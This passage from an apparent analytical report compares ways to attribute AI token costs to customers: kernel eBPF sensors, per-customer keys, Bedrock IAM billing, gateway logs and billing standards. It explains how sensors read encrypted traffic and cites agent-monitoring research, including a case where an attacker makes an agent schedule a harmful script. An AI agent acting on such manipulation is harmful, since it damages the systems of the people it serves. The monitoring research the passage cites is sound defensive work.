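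Speed hardly matters for the decision about South's fee, because the company needs a month of reliable costs and can wait a few days for them.

### Whether DoiT is the only vendor

Kinha also told CRN that DoiT was "the only vendor" with real-time, kernel-level attribution of shared cloud costs "that doesn't depend on anyone reporting anything". The claim about reporting is too strong, because Attribute takes billing data from providers and reads customer identifiers that engineers put in the traffic. Whether DoiT is the only vendor with real-time, kernel-level attribution depends on what counts as attribution.

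OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common tools and formats for monitoring software, also uses eBPF to record AI calls. Its free program, OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI), records calls to OpenAI and Anthropic, including details from their contents, without changes to the application's code. OBI works with programs written in Java, Python, Go and several other languages.

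OBI can also identify customers in some cases. OpenTelemetry's *OBI Gives Incident Response the Request Context It Needs* shows how to add a customer's ID from an HTTP header to the record of each request by changing only OBI's settings. This was meant to help engineers see which customers a fault affected, but the same record could show that a request came from South. The example hides the contents of an authorisation header but leaves the customer's ID readable.

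Commercial products do similar things. The monitoring company groundcover sells an eBPF sensor that captures model calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock without an SDK, according to groundcover's *LLM Observability*. The sensor records input and output token counts, model versions and errors. Datadog uses eBPF to connect network traffic to containers and separately sells a tool for AI costs, so it already has some of the technology it would need to build a rival product. OpenLIT, another open-source tool, tracks the cost of model calls and advertises "zero-code instrumentation", though it may not work through the kernel.

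OBI does not replace Attribute. To turn a record that South's support agent used 11,000 tokens into a cost, someone has to apply the right price to each kind of token, check the total against the bill, and decide what to do with charges that match no request. OpenTelemetry describes OBI's output as generic and still recommends manual instrumentation for companies that want to record custom details. Attribute adds billing connections, cost calculations and a way to handle shared databases and networks. DoiT says it has applied for a patent on the method.

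This is worth more to customers whose AI costs are harder to assign. If the software company's only AI cost were the $2,340 token bill, and its requests already carried customer IDs, its engineers could probably get a usable answer themselves by combining OBI's records with a price list. This would be much harder if North and South also shared GPUs, several databases and a large network bill. Kinha's claim may be true of a complete product that assigns all these costs from kernel measurements, but groundcover and OpenTelemetry already offer the recording part.

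## The rival case: label requests and read providers' records

The main argument against a kernel sensor is that the software company already has the information it needs. When a user at South asks the support agent a question, the agent has to identify the user's company to fetch South's documents and not North's. The provider counts the tokens to charge for them and returns the count with the answer. If the software company records the customer's name and the token count together, it can price the request itself without installing anything in an operating system.

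Mike Fuller of the Tokenomics Foundation, the standards body that DoiT joined in August, recommends a similar approach in a TFiR interview, *Open Frameworks for AI Token Visibility, Governance, and ROI*. He thinks providers' bills are too coarse, but that fully detailed ones would be too big to use. The software company's invoice has three lines. If it had a line for each kind of token in each request, it would have 300,000, each for less than a cent on average. Fuller would keep the bill fairly short and use observability data, the records that programs keep of their own activity, alongside it to show which teams and applications used the tokens.

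A company can do this in several ways, depending on where it attaches the customer's name.

### A separate key for each customer and feature

The most direct way to separate the costs is to label each request sent to the provider. The company creates four API keys, one for each combination of customer and feature. When the support agent works for South, it sends its requests with the South support key. At the end of the month, the company groups the provider's cost records by key and gets $585, $117, $234 and $1,404. It doesn't need a price list because the provider has already applied its own prices, including the discount on cached text.

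This works with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose records can be grouped by key. Datadog lists no key for Google's Gemini and Vertex AI, so the company would need four Google projects instead.

Engineers have to store the keys safely and write code that picks the right one for each request. Four keys are easy to manage, but with 500 customers and four features, the company would need 2,000 keys, plus four more for each new customer. Separate keys therefore suit a company that has a few large customers or only wants costs by feature.

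If the agent picks the wrong key, the provider charges the wrong customer's account and the total still looks right. The method also fails with the gateway in the example, because every request goes out under the gateway's own key. The gateway could hold all four keys and choose among them, but it would first have to identify the customer for each request.

Many companies would also have to repeat the work with several suppliers. In the Tokenomics Foundation's *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026), a survey with 472 responses, about half of the AI users bought or hosted AI in four of the six ways it asked about. The survey also found that 64% used AI built into other products, such as the coding assistant Cursor, whose customers usually have to accept the vendor's labels.

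### Amazon's bill by caller

Amazon Bedrock can separate callers without a key for each customer. In April 2026 AWS added the caller's identity to its detailed billing data (*Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role*, 2026). IAM is the AWS system that controls which people and programs may use which services. A program needs an IAM identity to call Bedrock, so the label already exists for security reasons and nobody has to remember to add it.

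Suppose the summary feature and the support agent call Bedrock directly, each under its own role, an identity that a program takes on temporarily. Once the company turns on the identity column in its billing export, the bill separately shows $819 for the summary feature and $1,521 for the agent, with no change to either program.

Separating North from South takes more work. The program, or the gateway if there is one, has to take on the role separately for each customer. It names each session, such as "south-support", and attaches tags for the customer and the feature. AWS's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* recommends this method for gateways and for software companies with many customers. The gateway can reuse each session for up to an hour, so four sessions running all day would need about 96 requests to Amazon's identity service, compared with about 3,300 requests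 to the model.

If Bedrock charged the prices in the example, the month's bill would add up as follows:

| Session | Input, fresh and cached | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| north-summary | $210 | $375 | $585 |
| north-support | $42 | $75 | $117 |
| south-summary | $84 | $150 | $234 |
| south-support | $504 | $900 | $1,404 |

This answers the question about South's fee with figures from the bill. It would not explain why a particular conversation was expensive, because the finest detail is one line per type of use per day, according to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*. South's support agent would appear as about $47 a day. For single requests, AWS refers companies to its logs of model calls. Those logs include the session's name but not its tags, so a company that identifies a customer only in a tag will not find that customer in the logs.

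Setting this up requires access to the account that pays the AWS bill, because only that account can activate tags for billing. Like other tags, these don't apply to earlier costs.

AWS also designed the feature to stop people mislabelling their own spending. According to a discussion on AWS re:Post, the company's support forum, internal charges become unreliable if users can set their own cost tags when they make a request. When employees log in through a company identity system, their tags arrive in a signed message that the employees cannot alter. A gateway that creates sessions for customers lacks this protection unless it checks who the customer is.

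AWS acknowledges that without separate sessions, all of a gateway's traffic appears on the bill as one identity. Separate sessions solve this for Bedrock, but not for requests that the same gateway sends directly to OpenAI or Google.

### A gateway that keeps its own accounts

A gateway can also record the costs itself, whichever provider it uses. Traefik, which sells one, gives a worked example in Traefik's *Track AI Inference Costs by Team*. Three fictional teams (engineering, marketing and data science) share one OpenAI service. The gateway handles their requests in five steps:

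1. Each team registers its application and receives a key to the gateway. The key to OpenAI stays with the gateway.
2. A program sends a request with its team's key, and the gateway looks up the application's name.
3. The gateway forwards the request to OpenAI under the shared key.
4. OpenAI returns the answer with the token counts. The gateway records the counts together with the model and the application's name.
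5. The gateway estimates the cost from a built-in price list. The company can use its own prices instead, for example if it has negotiated a discount.

OpenAI still has only one caller on its books, but the company no longer depends on OpenAI to tell the teams apart.

In Traefik's guide, the key identifies an application. The software company could register four applications and use their keys in the same way as provider keys, but it would have the same difficulty as it gained customers. LiteLLM, another gateway, would suit North and South better because it can store the key, the team and the end customer for every call, according to DoiT's *Bring LiteLLM gateway spend into Cloud Intelligence™*. The company would then need only two keys, one per feature. The program would add the customer's name to each request, so the company could sign up another 500 customers without creating a new key.

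To track costs by team, whoever runs the gateway does most of the work. With Traefik, they change a few lines of configuration and connect the gateway to a database of measurements and a dashboard. Tracking costs by customer also requires changing the programs. Engineers can add the customer's name in one place if all of the agent's model calls pass through one piece of shared code. Otherwise, they have to find every call, which is the weakness DoiT identifies in the SDK.

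A gateway's cost figures are estimates, and they can be inaccurate if the gateway distinguishes too few kinds of token. The token measurement in Traefik's guide separates only input from output. Suppose two requests each have 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. One reuses 8,000 input tokens from the cache and costs $0.0234, as in the earlier example. The other uses no cache and costs $0.045. An estimate based only on input and output would be the same for both. Even if the company scaled its estimates to match the invoice, it would assign $0.0342 to each request, overcharging the first by 46% and undercharging the second by 24%. Recording cached tokens separately would fix this, and the provider already reports them. Traefik's built-in cost estimate may already allow for the discount, which a buyer should check.

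Some requests also go uncounted. When Traefik's gateway enforces a token budget, it counts a request only once the response arrives, so it doesn't count requests that the client abandons before then. The provider may still charge for the text it had generated. Before DoiT bought it, Attribute similarly argued that logs don't fully capture failed calls and retries. The company using the gateway can measure the uncounted usage by comparing the gateway's total with the provider's invoice, but it may not be able to tell which customer's requests are missing.

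### Whether a label survives the gateway

Heinemann (2026), in *DoiT Becomes Founding Member of the Tokenomics Foundation*, writes that "No tag survives the hop through a gateway" and that gateways, shared GPUs and agents together make tagging "effectively impossible". This is often true of the provider's bill.

The claim is wrong about what the company can know. The gateway handles both connections that Attribute's sensor would observe, so it can write the caller and the token count into the same record. The label doesn't have to go beyond the gateway, though on Bedrock it even reaches the bill if each customer has a separate session.

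DoiT sells a product that relies on this, the LiteLLM import in its older Cloud Intelligence platform. The import brings in one record per model call and produces reports by feature and customer if the programs supply those names. DoiT describes the gateway's records as "some of the richest cost data in your company". The import can also fetch up to two years of past calls if the company has kept them, whereas a sensor records only what happens after someone installs it. A company that had labelled its requests all along could therefore find out in March what South had cost in February.

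Heinemann's claim applies to gateways that don't identify callers. A company that runs its own gateway can identify them by giving each program its own gateway key, keeping the provider's keys where the programs can't reach them, and refusing requests without a valid gateway key. Cloudflare, which sells a gateway and uses it for its own staff, takes each employee's identity from the signed token issued at login and attaches it to the model request, so employees don't have to label anything.

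Requests are harder to trace when one program works for many customers. A key can prove that the support agent made a request, but the agent supplies the customer's name, North or South. The gateway can reject a request with no name, but it can verify the name only if the agent also passes along something signed, such as the token the customer's user received at login. A job that runs overnight may have no logged-in user and so no such token.

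Agents that start other agents raise the same problem. In Solovey's example of a thousand sub-agents, each one could inherit the customer's name from the agent that started it, and the gateway would charge all of them to South. This works if the shared code passes the name on automatically, but not if a sub-agent makes its calls through different code. The company also couldn't tell from these labels which sub-agent was expensive unless it had given each one a separate name.

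Attribute argues that labelling works in testing but that such gaps grow later, as new services, retries and alternative routes send requests without the right fields. This seems plausible, although Attribute offers no measurements. Even a small gap could matter to the software company. If a tenth of South's support requests, 6,000 in all, reached the gateway without a customer name, the company couldn't assign $140.40 of support costs, and South's recorded cost would fall from $1,638 to $1,497.60. South pays $1,500, so the company would see a profit of $2.40 instead of a loss of $138.

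At least the company would know that $140.40 was missing. DoiT offers LiteLLM users a report on how much of their spending carries a feature label, and the same check for customer names would show that the $2.40 was unreliable. The company could also have the gateway refuse unlabelled requests, but then South's users would get errors whenever an engineer forgot the field. Most companies would probably rather have an incomplete cost report than a product that returns errors.

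Other gaps are harder to close. If a program has its own OpenAI key and bypasses the gateway, the gateway has no record of its requests, and the company would have to use the key to trace the charge on its invoice. If another firm operates the gateway, the company gets only the fields that firm chooses to store. If the agent combines questions from North and South into one request, the provider returns one token count for both. A sensor would record the same count, so DoiT too would need a rule for dividing it.

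Attribute's advantage at the gateway is therefore narrower than Heinemann suggests. Its sensor may be able to take South's identifier from the user's original question when the agent leaves it out of the model call. That would help a company whose engineers can't or won't change the agent, but the sensor would add little at the gateway if the agent already sends the customer's name.

### Joining the records afterwards

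Some companies can avoid changing their programs by combining records they already have. Datadog does this for OpenAI and Anthropic costs. Broner and Meyer explain that when the bill gives only a workspace's total cost, Datadog divides it among keys and users in proportion to its own usage measurements. If the South support key accounted for 60% of the use in a $2,340 workspace, Datadog would assign it $1,404.

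The company can then group the results, for example by mapping each employee's email address to a team when tracking staff use of AI at work. Datadog supplies ready-made rules for the first step, so this method requires less engineering work than any other here. Finance staff can maintain the list of who belongs to which team.

Similarly, Finout's "virtual tags" are rules that group lines of a bill under an owner without anyone changing the resource that produced the cost. Finout, Vantage and Datadog can combine AI costs with the rest of a company's cloud bill, which a gateway cannot do by itself. This matters if South's support agent also incurs large database charges.

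But a rule can use only what is in the records, so it can't separate North from South if the gateway used one key and kept no log. Datadog lets customers divide a shared cost by each team's share of other spending or by a measure of use. Dividing it by other spending would produce a complete report even where nobody had recorded use, but the report would reflect the company's assumption rather than what North and South did. Datadog also has a feature that divides the cost of a shared AI gateway among the teams, users or services that sent the requests, but it too needs some record of who sent them.

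Splitting costs by total tokens would treat cached and fresh text alike, repeating the error in the gateway example. Datadog's cost data separates cached input, cache writes and output, so a company could divide the cost of each separately if its usage records had the same detail.

Comparing two sets of records can also expose errors in either. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that the travel company Priceline was seeing discrepancies between the usage its vendors reported and its own data. The provider's count decides what a customer pays, but it can be wrong. If the software company's gateway had recorded 100,000 requests and the provider had charged for 104,000, the company would have reason to look for a program that bypassed the gateway, and then to question the bill. A sensor could provide the same check.

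### Common formats for bills and requests

OpenAI and Anthropic count input tokens differently, so anyone combining their records has to write a conversion and update it whenever either provider changes its format.

FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, is meant to remove this work for bills. It gives providers a common set of columns, with the same names and rules for what may go in them. In SiliconANGLE's *AI token economics drives FOCUS specification updates* (2026), Shawn Alpay of the FinOps Foundation said a company should be able to load data from every provider into one database and analyse it in the same way. He said about 68% of organisations that spend at least $100 million a year are using or trying FOCUS data. Smaller companies may well be further behind.

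FOCUS began with public cloud bills, and its treatment of AI is still developing. Version 1.4 came out in June 2026, and the Tokenomics Foundation's roadmap includes better reporting of token costs in version 1.5 and later. A common definition of "input tokens" would prevent 10,000 tokens from being counted as 18,000, but the bill still wouldn't include North's name because the provider doesn't know it.

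The OpenTelemetry project, whose eBPF tool is an alternative to part of Attribute, also maintains naming conventions for records of AI calls. These apply at the time of the request, before there is a bill. Traefik's gateway follows them in its records, storing the model under `gen_ai.response.model` and the kind of token under `gen_ai.token.type`. If the company switched to another gateway that used the same names, it could keep most of its reports.

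Traefik's records identify the caller with `app_name` and `app_id`, which are outside this family of names and come from Traefik's own key management system. Another gateway might call the same thing a team or a virtual key, so the company would have to translate the labels it cares about most. It could reduce this work by choosing its own names for customer and feature and using them everywhere, including in its AWS session tags.

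With both standards, the company could add up the requests for each model, day and kind of token, compare each total with the matching line of the bill, and divide the billed amount among the customers named in the requests. In the example month, 60% of each line would go to South's support agent. The arithmetic is the same whether the names come from a gateway or a sensor, so DoiT could benefit from these standards too.

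### The Tokenomics Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Tokenomics Foundation on 4 August with 30 initial members. DoiT's Amit Kinha sits on its governing board. Finout and Vantage are also founding members, so a buyer can learn little from membership about which method works better.

Besides attribution, the foundation plans to define the different kinds of token, model the full cost of AI beyond tokens, and standardize how to calculate "cost per call". The last could be useful to the software company, which needs to know what it costs to serve South, because the cost per token can fall while each support conversation gets longer and more expensive. The foundation also plans a method called Big-T for classifying how complex a piece of AI work is before a company chooses a model for it.

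Heinemann describes Attribute as "delivering what the Foundation is setting out to standardize", but the Foundation's published plans concern definitions, billing formats and measures of value, and don't require measurement in the kernel. Fuller advises collecting usage measurements, pulling whatever billing data is available and pressing providers for more. Either a sensor or a gateway can collect such measurements.

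Since the launch, the foundation has opened a course and certification in the basics of AI token costs. On 23 September it published its survey as a "release candidate", a version close to final. Asked what they wanted from model and token providers, 23% of respondents said more transparent and detailed data, and only 4% said lower prices. People who answer a survey on token costs are likely to care more about data than most customers do, but the gap is still large. In addition, 27% named visibility and attribution of spending among their biggest challenges. These answers support DoiT's complaint about providers' records. However, respondents wanted providers to improve those records, which would also make the rival methods work better.

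The foundation may have limited power to bring that about. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans for it in June and promised to bring together AI buyers, large cloud companies and "frontier model providers". The members named in August include Oracle, IBM and the GPU cloud Nebius, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Google or Microsoft. A provider can adopt a format without joining the body behind it, and AWS improved Bedrock's billing data before the foundation existed. Still, the software company can't write OpenAI's cost records. For now it controls only the records it joins to them, which show which customer each request is for.

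## What a sensor can see, and what access it needs

DoiT's case for measuring in the kernel assumes that the sensor can read a model request, but programs encrypt these requests before sending them. When South's support agent contacts a provider, its machine encrypts the message with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind HTTPS web addresses. Software that copies the outgoing packets can detect which service the agent contacted, when, and roughly how much text it sent, but not which model it used, how many tokens it consumed or that South was the customer. eBPF doesn't change this, according to *Is observing TLS traffic through eBPF a security risk?*, an article by SUSE, which sells Linux and monitoring software.

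### How a sensor reads an encrypted message

The usual answer is to copy the message before the program encrypts it. Most programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL, which has one function for sending text (`SSL_write`) and one for receiving it (`SSL_read`). eBPF can attach a small program, called a uprobe, to functions like these as well as to events in the kernel. For South's request, it would work like this:

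1. The support agent writes its request as readable text and passes it to `SSL_write`.
2. A uprobe runs as the function starts. It copies the text and notes which process and connection it belongs to.
3. The library encrypts the text, and the kernel sends the scrambled version.
4. The provider's answer arrives scrambled, and `SSL_read` decrypts it.
5. A second uprobe runs as `SSL_read` finishes and copies the readable answer, including the provider's token counts.
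6. A program outside the kernel joins the pieces together, because providers often send an answer in many small parts, and picks out the fields it needs.

The sensor doesn't need the provider's encryption keys because it reads the message on a machine where the agent has it unencrypted. The message stays encrypted on the network.

### What DoiT has published about its method

DoiT describes a sensor that "safely inspects network packets from within the kernel". If the traffic is encrypted, inspecting packets alone would yield only scrambled text, and DoiT doesn't explain how Attribute reads that traffic.

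But Attribute must be getting readable text from somewhere. It lists four Bedrock operations that it captures by name, and DoiT's sample event includes the path of each request. TLS hides both the names and the paths.

Hooks on encryption libraries are the most likely explanation, but there are others. Companies often leave traffic between their own programs unencrypted. If the support agent calls the gateway over an unencrypted connection, a sensor could read the question and the token counts there instead of on the encrypted connection to the provider. Some systems also handle encryption inside the kernel, where a sensor could attach to a different function. Each method would miss different traffic, so the documented limits of other tools may not apply to Attribute, but a buyer can use them to decide what to ask DoiT.

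### AgentSight and AgentLoupe

Two research systems show that the library method works on AI agents. One of them, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), attaches uprobes to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` and separately records the processes an agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It links a model's response to later actions using three clues: whether the agent's process started the process that acted, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a file name or command in the response reappeared in the action. A second AI model then reads the combined record and looks for problems.

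Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight for security and debugging, but two of their three case studies are also about wasted money. In one, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight identified the loop and its cause. In the other, six coding agents delayed each other by locking files that the others needed. A gateway's log would have shown the extra model calls but not the locked files that caused them, so a company can learn more about why an agent was expensive by watching the whole machine.

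*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, argues that AgentSight can't trace an action back to an agent when the action happens much later or in a process that the agent didn't start. In its main example, an attacker gets an agent to schedule a harmful script. The operating system's scheduler runs the script an hour later, after the agent has exited.

AgentLoupe attaches a label to each exchange with the model and keeps it in the kernel. A process the agent starts inherits the label, a file takes the label of the process that writes to it, and any process that later opens the file takes the file's label. In the test, these labels connected the scheduled script to the request that had created it.

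A cost tool could use the same idea for an agent that starts a thousand sub-agents overnight. If each sub-agent ran as a separate process on the same machine, it would inherit its parent's label. AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and links it to the old one, so the tool would have to follow those links to add up the cost. The labels probably wouldn't help if the sub-agents were parallel calls within one process or ran on other machines.

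Both teams measured how much their systems slowed down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three kinds of task. Bao and colleagues also tested AgentSight on their own machine.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, tested by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
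| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The teams' averages for AgentSight match, which is reassuring, but each team ran each task only three or five times, and results for single tasks vary. Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing labels around. With that turned off, the running times of the three tasks changed by +1.7%, +3.1% and −0.1%. The negative figure suggests that much of these small differences may be noise.

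A gateway handling hundreds of requests a second puts more load on a sensor than one coding agent does. Speedscale's *eBPF Traffic Collection*, the guide to a commercial tool that captures network traffic, reports that the tool's hooks add less than two microseconds to each network send or receive. At 1,000 requests a second, the tool's own containers used about half a processor core. According to the guide, the kernel counts the hooks' processor use as part of the observed program's, not the collector's. Zimmermann (2025), in *Attribute™ Sensor is Now Officially Certified for GKE Autopilot*, gives DoiT's figure of at most 5% of processor use. If that figure counts only the sensor's own process, it may leave out part of the overhead.

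Neither research team compared its token counts with a provider's bill, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often a label reaches the wrong process or fails to arrive. The results show that a sensor can read an agent's encrypted traffic with modest overhead, but they don't show that it would assign $1,404 to South's support agent.

### Programs that the hooks miss

A uprobe needs to know exactly where in a program the encryption function is, and this depends on the language, the library and how the engineers built the program. Speedscale publishes unusually clear limits for its own tool:

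| Kind of program | What the tool needs | Encrypted traffic it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Python, PHP, Node.js and .NET | Version 3 of OpenSSL | Programs using older versions, or the related libraries BoringSSL and LibreSSL |
| Go | The table of function names in the finished program | Programs whose engineers removed the table, often to save space |
| Rust, with the rustls library | The same table, and a recent version of the tool | Programs without the table, and some heavily optimised ones |
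| Java and Kotlin | A component inside the program | Connection types that the component doesn't support |

Other developers have had the same problems. According to the open-source monitoring project Pixie, engineers almost always build BoringSSL into the program itself, which makes its functions harder to find than those in a separate library file. In NJannasch.Dev's *Reading HTTPS Traffic with eBPF Uprobes*, a developer monitoring an AI agent found that hooks on the system's copy of OpenSSL caught nothing because Node.js carries its own copy.

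Coroot, another monitoring tool, could not observe Java's encrypted traffic until March 2026, according to *Making encrypted Java traffic observable with eBPF* (Sivko, 2026). With OpenSSL, the call that encrypts a message also sends it, so a tool can easily match the text to its connection. The match is much less obvious with rustls, a Rust encryption library, according to *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* (Sivko, 2026).

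Vendors can close some of these gaps. AgentLoupe, for example, reads BoringSSL, which Speedscale doesn't. But Attribute's own Java component is an exception to Palmer's claim that an eBPF sensor "works the same way regardless of how an application was written".

Two further limits could affect a cost report even when the sensor supports the library. The first is message size. AgentLoupe copies at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record, or roughly 33,000 tokens of English. The example request, with 10,000 input tokens, would fit. By the fortieth step of a runaway support conversation, the agent would be sending 40,000 tokens, and AgentLoupe would cut off the end and mark the record as incomplete. Cutting off a request might not affect the reported cost, because the token counts come with the answer. Cutting off an answer could lose the counts, which providers often put at the end.

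The second limit is that a sensor can copy a token count only if the provider sends one. Coralogix's *eBPF application auto-instrumentation with OBI*, a guide to OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool, notes that the tool exports token use only when the provider reports it. Some interfaces leave the count out of a streamed answer unless the program asks for it. A gateway can add that option to every request, but a passive sensor can't change what the program sends. The sensor could estimate the count from the text, but would miss any reasoning tokens the provider hides.

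### A gateway that pools its connections

Gateways often keep a few connections to a provider open and send many callers' requests over each. A newly installed sensor may have trouble reading connections that are already open. Speedscale can't read an HTTP/2 connection, which many requests can share, if it joins partway through, so it captures nothing until the program opens a new one. DoiT doesn't document this limit for Attribute, but restarting the gateway after installation would be a simple precaution.

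Matching incoming and outgoing requests is harder. Suppose questions from North and South reach the gateway together and leave over one pooled connection. A sensor on the gateway's machine might read all four messages, two in and two out, but it would still have to match each outgoing request to a customer. It could compare the text, use an identifying header if the gateway passes one on, or go by timing. At 100,000 requests a month, the software company sends one every 26 seconds on average, so timing would often be enough. Timing would be less reliable at 100 requests a second, because a 500-millisecond window would contain 50 requests.

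Attribute may be able to avoid this matching. Palmer writes that an eBPF sensor reads traffic "before the gateway aggregates it", and gateways usually return the provider's token counts to the program that made the request. A sensor on the agent's machine could then identify the caller and read the counts from the same exchange.

That approach would fail when the gateway does something the agent can't detect. If one provider fails midway through an answer and the gateway retries with another, the company may pay for both attempts while the agent receives only one count. If the gateway reuses a stored answer, the agent may receive a count for tokens the provider didn't charge for. These limits follow from how gateways work, and DoiT doesn't document how Attribute handles them.

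### When the traffic doesn't name the customer

A sensor can't read a customer identifier that the program never sends. Suppose the summary feature works through South's documents overnight. Nobody at South is logged in, and the call to the model contains only the text to summarise.

Attribute might still find South's ID in the database query that fetched the documents, because DoiT says the sensor can interpret traffic to Amazon's database service. It would then have to connect that query to the model call. DoiT doesn't describe this step, which would fail if the program fetched North's and South's documents in one query. AgentLoupe's labels could connect South's upload to the overnight job if both used a file on the same machine. The labels would probably be lost if the documents passed through a cloud storage service or a queue on someone else's machine, where most companies would put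 them.

DoiT advertises its per-customer costs as "observed, not inferred". That description is fair when the customer's ID and the token count appear in the same exchange. When they appear in separate messages, the link between them is an inference, even if it is usually correct. Engineers can avoid this inference by putting the customer's name in the model call, as the labelling methods require.

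### Serverless programs and employees' laptops

Some sensors can't run on serverless services because the cloud provider manages the machine and the customer supplies only the program. For this reason, Snyk, a security company, doesn't support its runtime sensor on Amazon's Fargate or on Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE Autopilot.

Attribute supports both Autopilot and Fargate. Google lets approved partner products run on Autopilot with the access they need, and Google Cloud's *Autopilot partners* lists Attribute's sensor. On Fargate, the sensor runs inside the customer's container, and customers normally can't load programs into the kernel, as eBPF requires. DoiT's Fargate guide doesn't mention eBPF, so this version probably uses another technique and may capture different information.

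Attribute's coverage of AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, is less clear. Attribute lists Lambda among the services whose costs it can assign, but says its sensor can be installed only on Kubernetes, ECS and EC2. Attribute may rely on billing data for Lambda, or on traffic that Lambda programs send to machines that do have a sensor. If a Lambda program calls Bedrock directly, Amazon's billing data, broken down by caller, would be a safer source for the cost.

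Laptops are even harder to monitor. According to DoiT, the documented sensor needs Linux kernel 5.10 or newer, and most developers' laptops run macOS or Windows. DoiT doesn't explicitly exclude those systems, but it documents no sensor for either one. If an engineer at the software company runs Claude Code on a Mac, Attribute would therefore need Anthropic's records to find the cost.

DoiT covers this case through its connection to Anthropic's billing data, which includes Claude Code. In its older platform, the records DoiT imports from Anthropic can name the user. For Claude Enterprise, those records go back up to 90 days and refresh every six hours, which is enough for a monthly report but slow for stopping a runaway agent.

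Coding tools can also report their own use. Langfuse, which makes software for tracing AI programs, collects records that GitHub Copilot exports natively and uses built-in hooks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to record each session. The later release of AgentSight can monitor several coding agents without the vendor's help, but it relies on eBPF and so presumably needs Linux. So for most laptops, DoiT's customers depend on the provider records and self-reporting that Attribute was meant to improve on.

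### Running as an administrator

A sensor needs extensive access rights. Installing Attribute on a single AWS machine requires administrator access. On Amazon's container service, DoiT runs the sensor as a "privileged" container that can access the host machine's processes and some of its files.

DoiT's description of the sensor as working in a "read-only, sandboxed environment" covers only part of the software. The kernel's verifier checks the small eBPF programs, but not the ordinary program needed to load them, collect their results and send the data to Attribute. A serious fault in that ordinary program, or a malicious update to it, could do far more damage than a fault in the eBPF code.

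A sensor may not need full administrator rights. Speedscale runs its collector as an ordinary user with six specific permissions. These are still powerful, since they let the collector inspect other programs and include one broad administrative permission. Even so, a buyer could reasonably ask whether DoiT can offer a similar setup.

The installer for single AWS machines always downloads the latest version of the sensor, so reinstalling it could introduce code that a company's security staff haven't reviewed. The version for Amazon's container service is easier to control because its template specifies a particular release. SUSE advises buyers to choose a product with a security model they can audit, preferably with open code. DoiT calls its sensor proprietary, while OpenTelemetry offers an alternative whose code anyone can inspect.

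### What the sensor keeps

To copy the token counts, a sensor has to handle the message that contains them, which usually also contains the model's answer. How much of the message it keeps depends on the vendor and the settings. groundcover captures full prompts and answers and lets customers redact them. New Relic, another monitoring company, records details such as the model, token counts and errors, and has a separate setting for capturing the text.

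DoiT says the sensor reads only agreed protocols, ignores cookies, doesn't parse or transmit passwords or keys, and removes personal data before sending anything to Attribute.

DoiT also describes the data as anonymised, which is hard to reconcile with reporting each customer's cost, because some field must distinguish South from North. If South is a company, its name is not personal data, but if the software company sold to individuals, a customer ID would refer to a person, and European law treats such data as personal even when the ID is only a code. DoiT's sample event also includes the request path, which could contain a name that redaction software might miss, as in `/users/jane.smith/chat`.

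DoiT's conflicting statements about JWTs may have a technical explanation. The part of a JWT that describes the user is usually encoded but not encrypted, so the sensor could read South's ID without keeping anything that would let someone log in, though it would still have to parse the token.

Customers can check much of this themselves, because DoiT lets them send the sensor's data through their own OpenTelemetry collector first, where they can inspect and filter it. Also blocking the sensor's other outgoing connections would make it harder for a faulty version to send data elsewhere. Customers could test the sensor by making a request that contains an invented name, card number and password, then searching the collected data for all three.

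The software company should also check whether it has promised in its contract to tell South which other firms handle South's data. If the sensor's records identify South's users, DoiT could be one of those firms.

### If someone breaks into the gateway or the sensor

A gateway that holds every provider key is an attractive target because an attacker who controlled it could run up charges on each account and read the prompts and answers passing through. An attacker who controlled a sensor with administrator rights could read other programs' memory, including database passwords and customer documents, on each machine where the sensor was installed. On the gateway's machine, the attacker could also copy the provider keys, because the gateway includes one in each request. Installing a sensor beside a gateway therefore adds to the existing risk.

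Attackers have compromised both gateways and monitoring software. In March 2026 they published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public service where Python programmers get packages. The code tried to steal passwords and keys from machines that installed it. In the best-known case involving monitoring software, SolarWinds in 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to a product with broad access to customers' networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. That attack did not involve eBPF. Both attacks came through releases that customers had reason to trust, so pinning the software to one version and reviewing updates before installing them would reduce the risk for gateways and sensors alike.

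These two cases don't show which kind of software attackers break into more often. Recovering from a break-in would probably be harder with a sensor, since the company might have to rebuild every machine that ran it. If a break-in affected only the gateway, the company could cancel the provider keys and issue new ones. But the code in the LiteLLM attack also looked for other passwords on the same machine. A gateway carries more risk of an outage, because requests stop if it does, while a passive sensor can usually fail without stopping the programs it observes.

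If the software company already runs a gateway, adding the customer's name to the gateway's log requires little extra access. A sensor gives another vendor's software administrator rights on each machine it covers. That is a lot of access to grant just to divide a $2,340 token bill, but it is easier to justify if the company also needs to divide large database and network costs.

To read costs from Anthropic's API platform, DoiT asks for an administrator key. DoiT says this key can't be used to call models or change the organisation's settings. A customer should confirm this with Anthropic, because its administrator keys could in the past be used to manage members and other keys. DoiT also offers a safer option, in which the customer keeps the key and runs a small program that requests only the billing data.

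### Costs with employees' names on them

Tracing AI costs inside a company can mean tracing them to individual employees, which makes a cost report also a record about those employees. According to Datadog's *Anthropic Usage and Costs*, the records for Anthropic's Enterprise plans name the user, and a company can also divide spending by product, including Claude Code.

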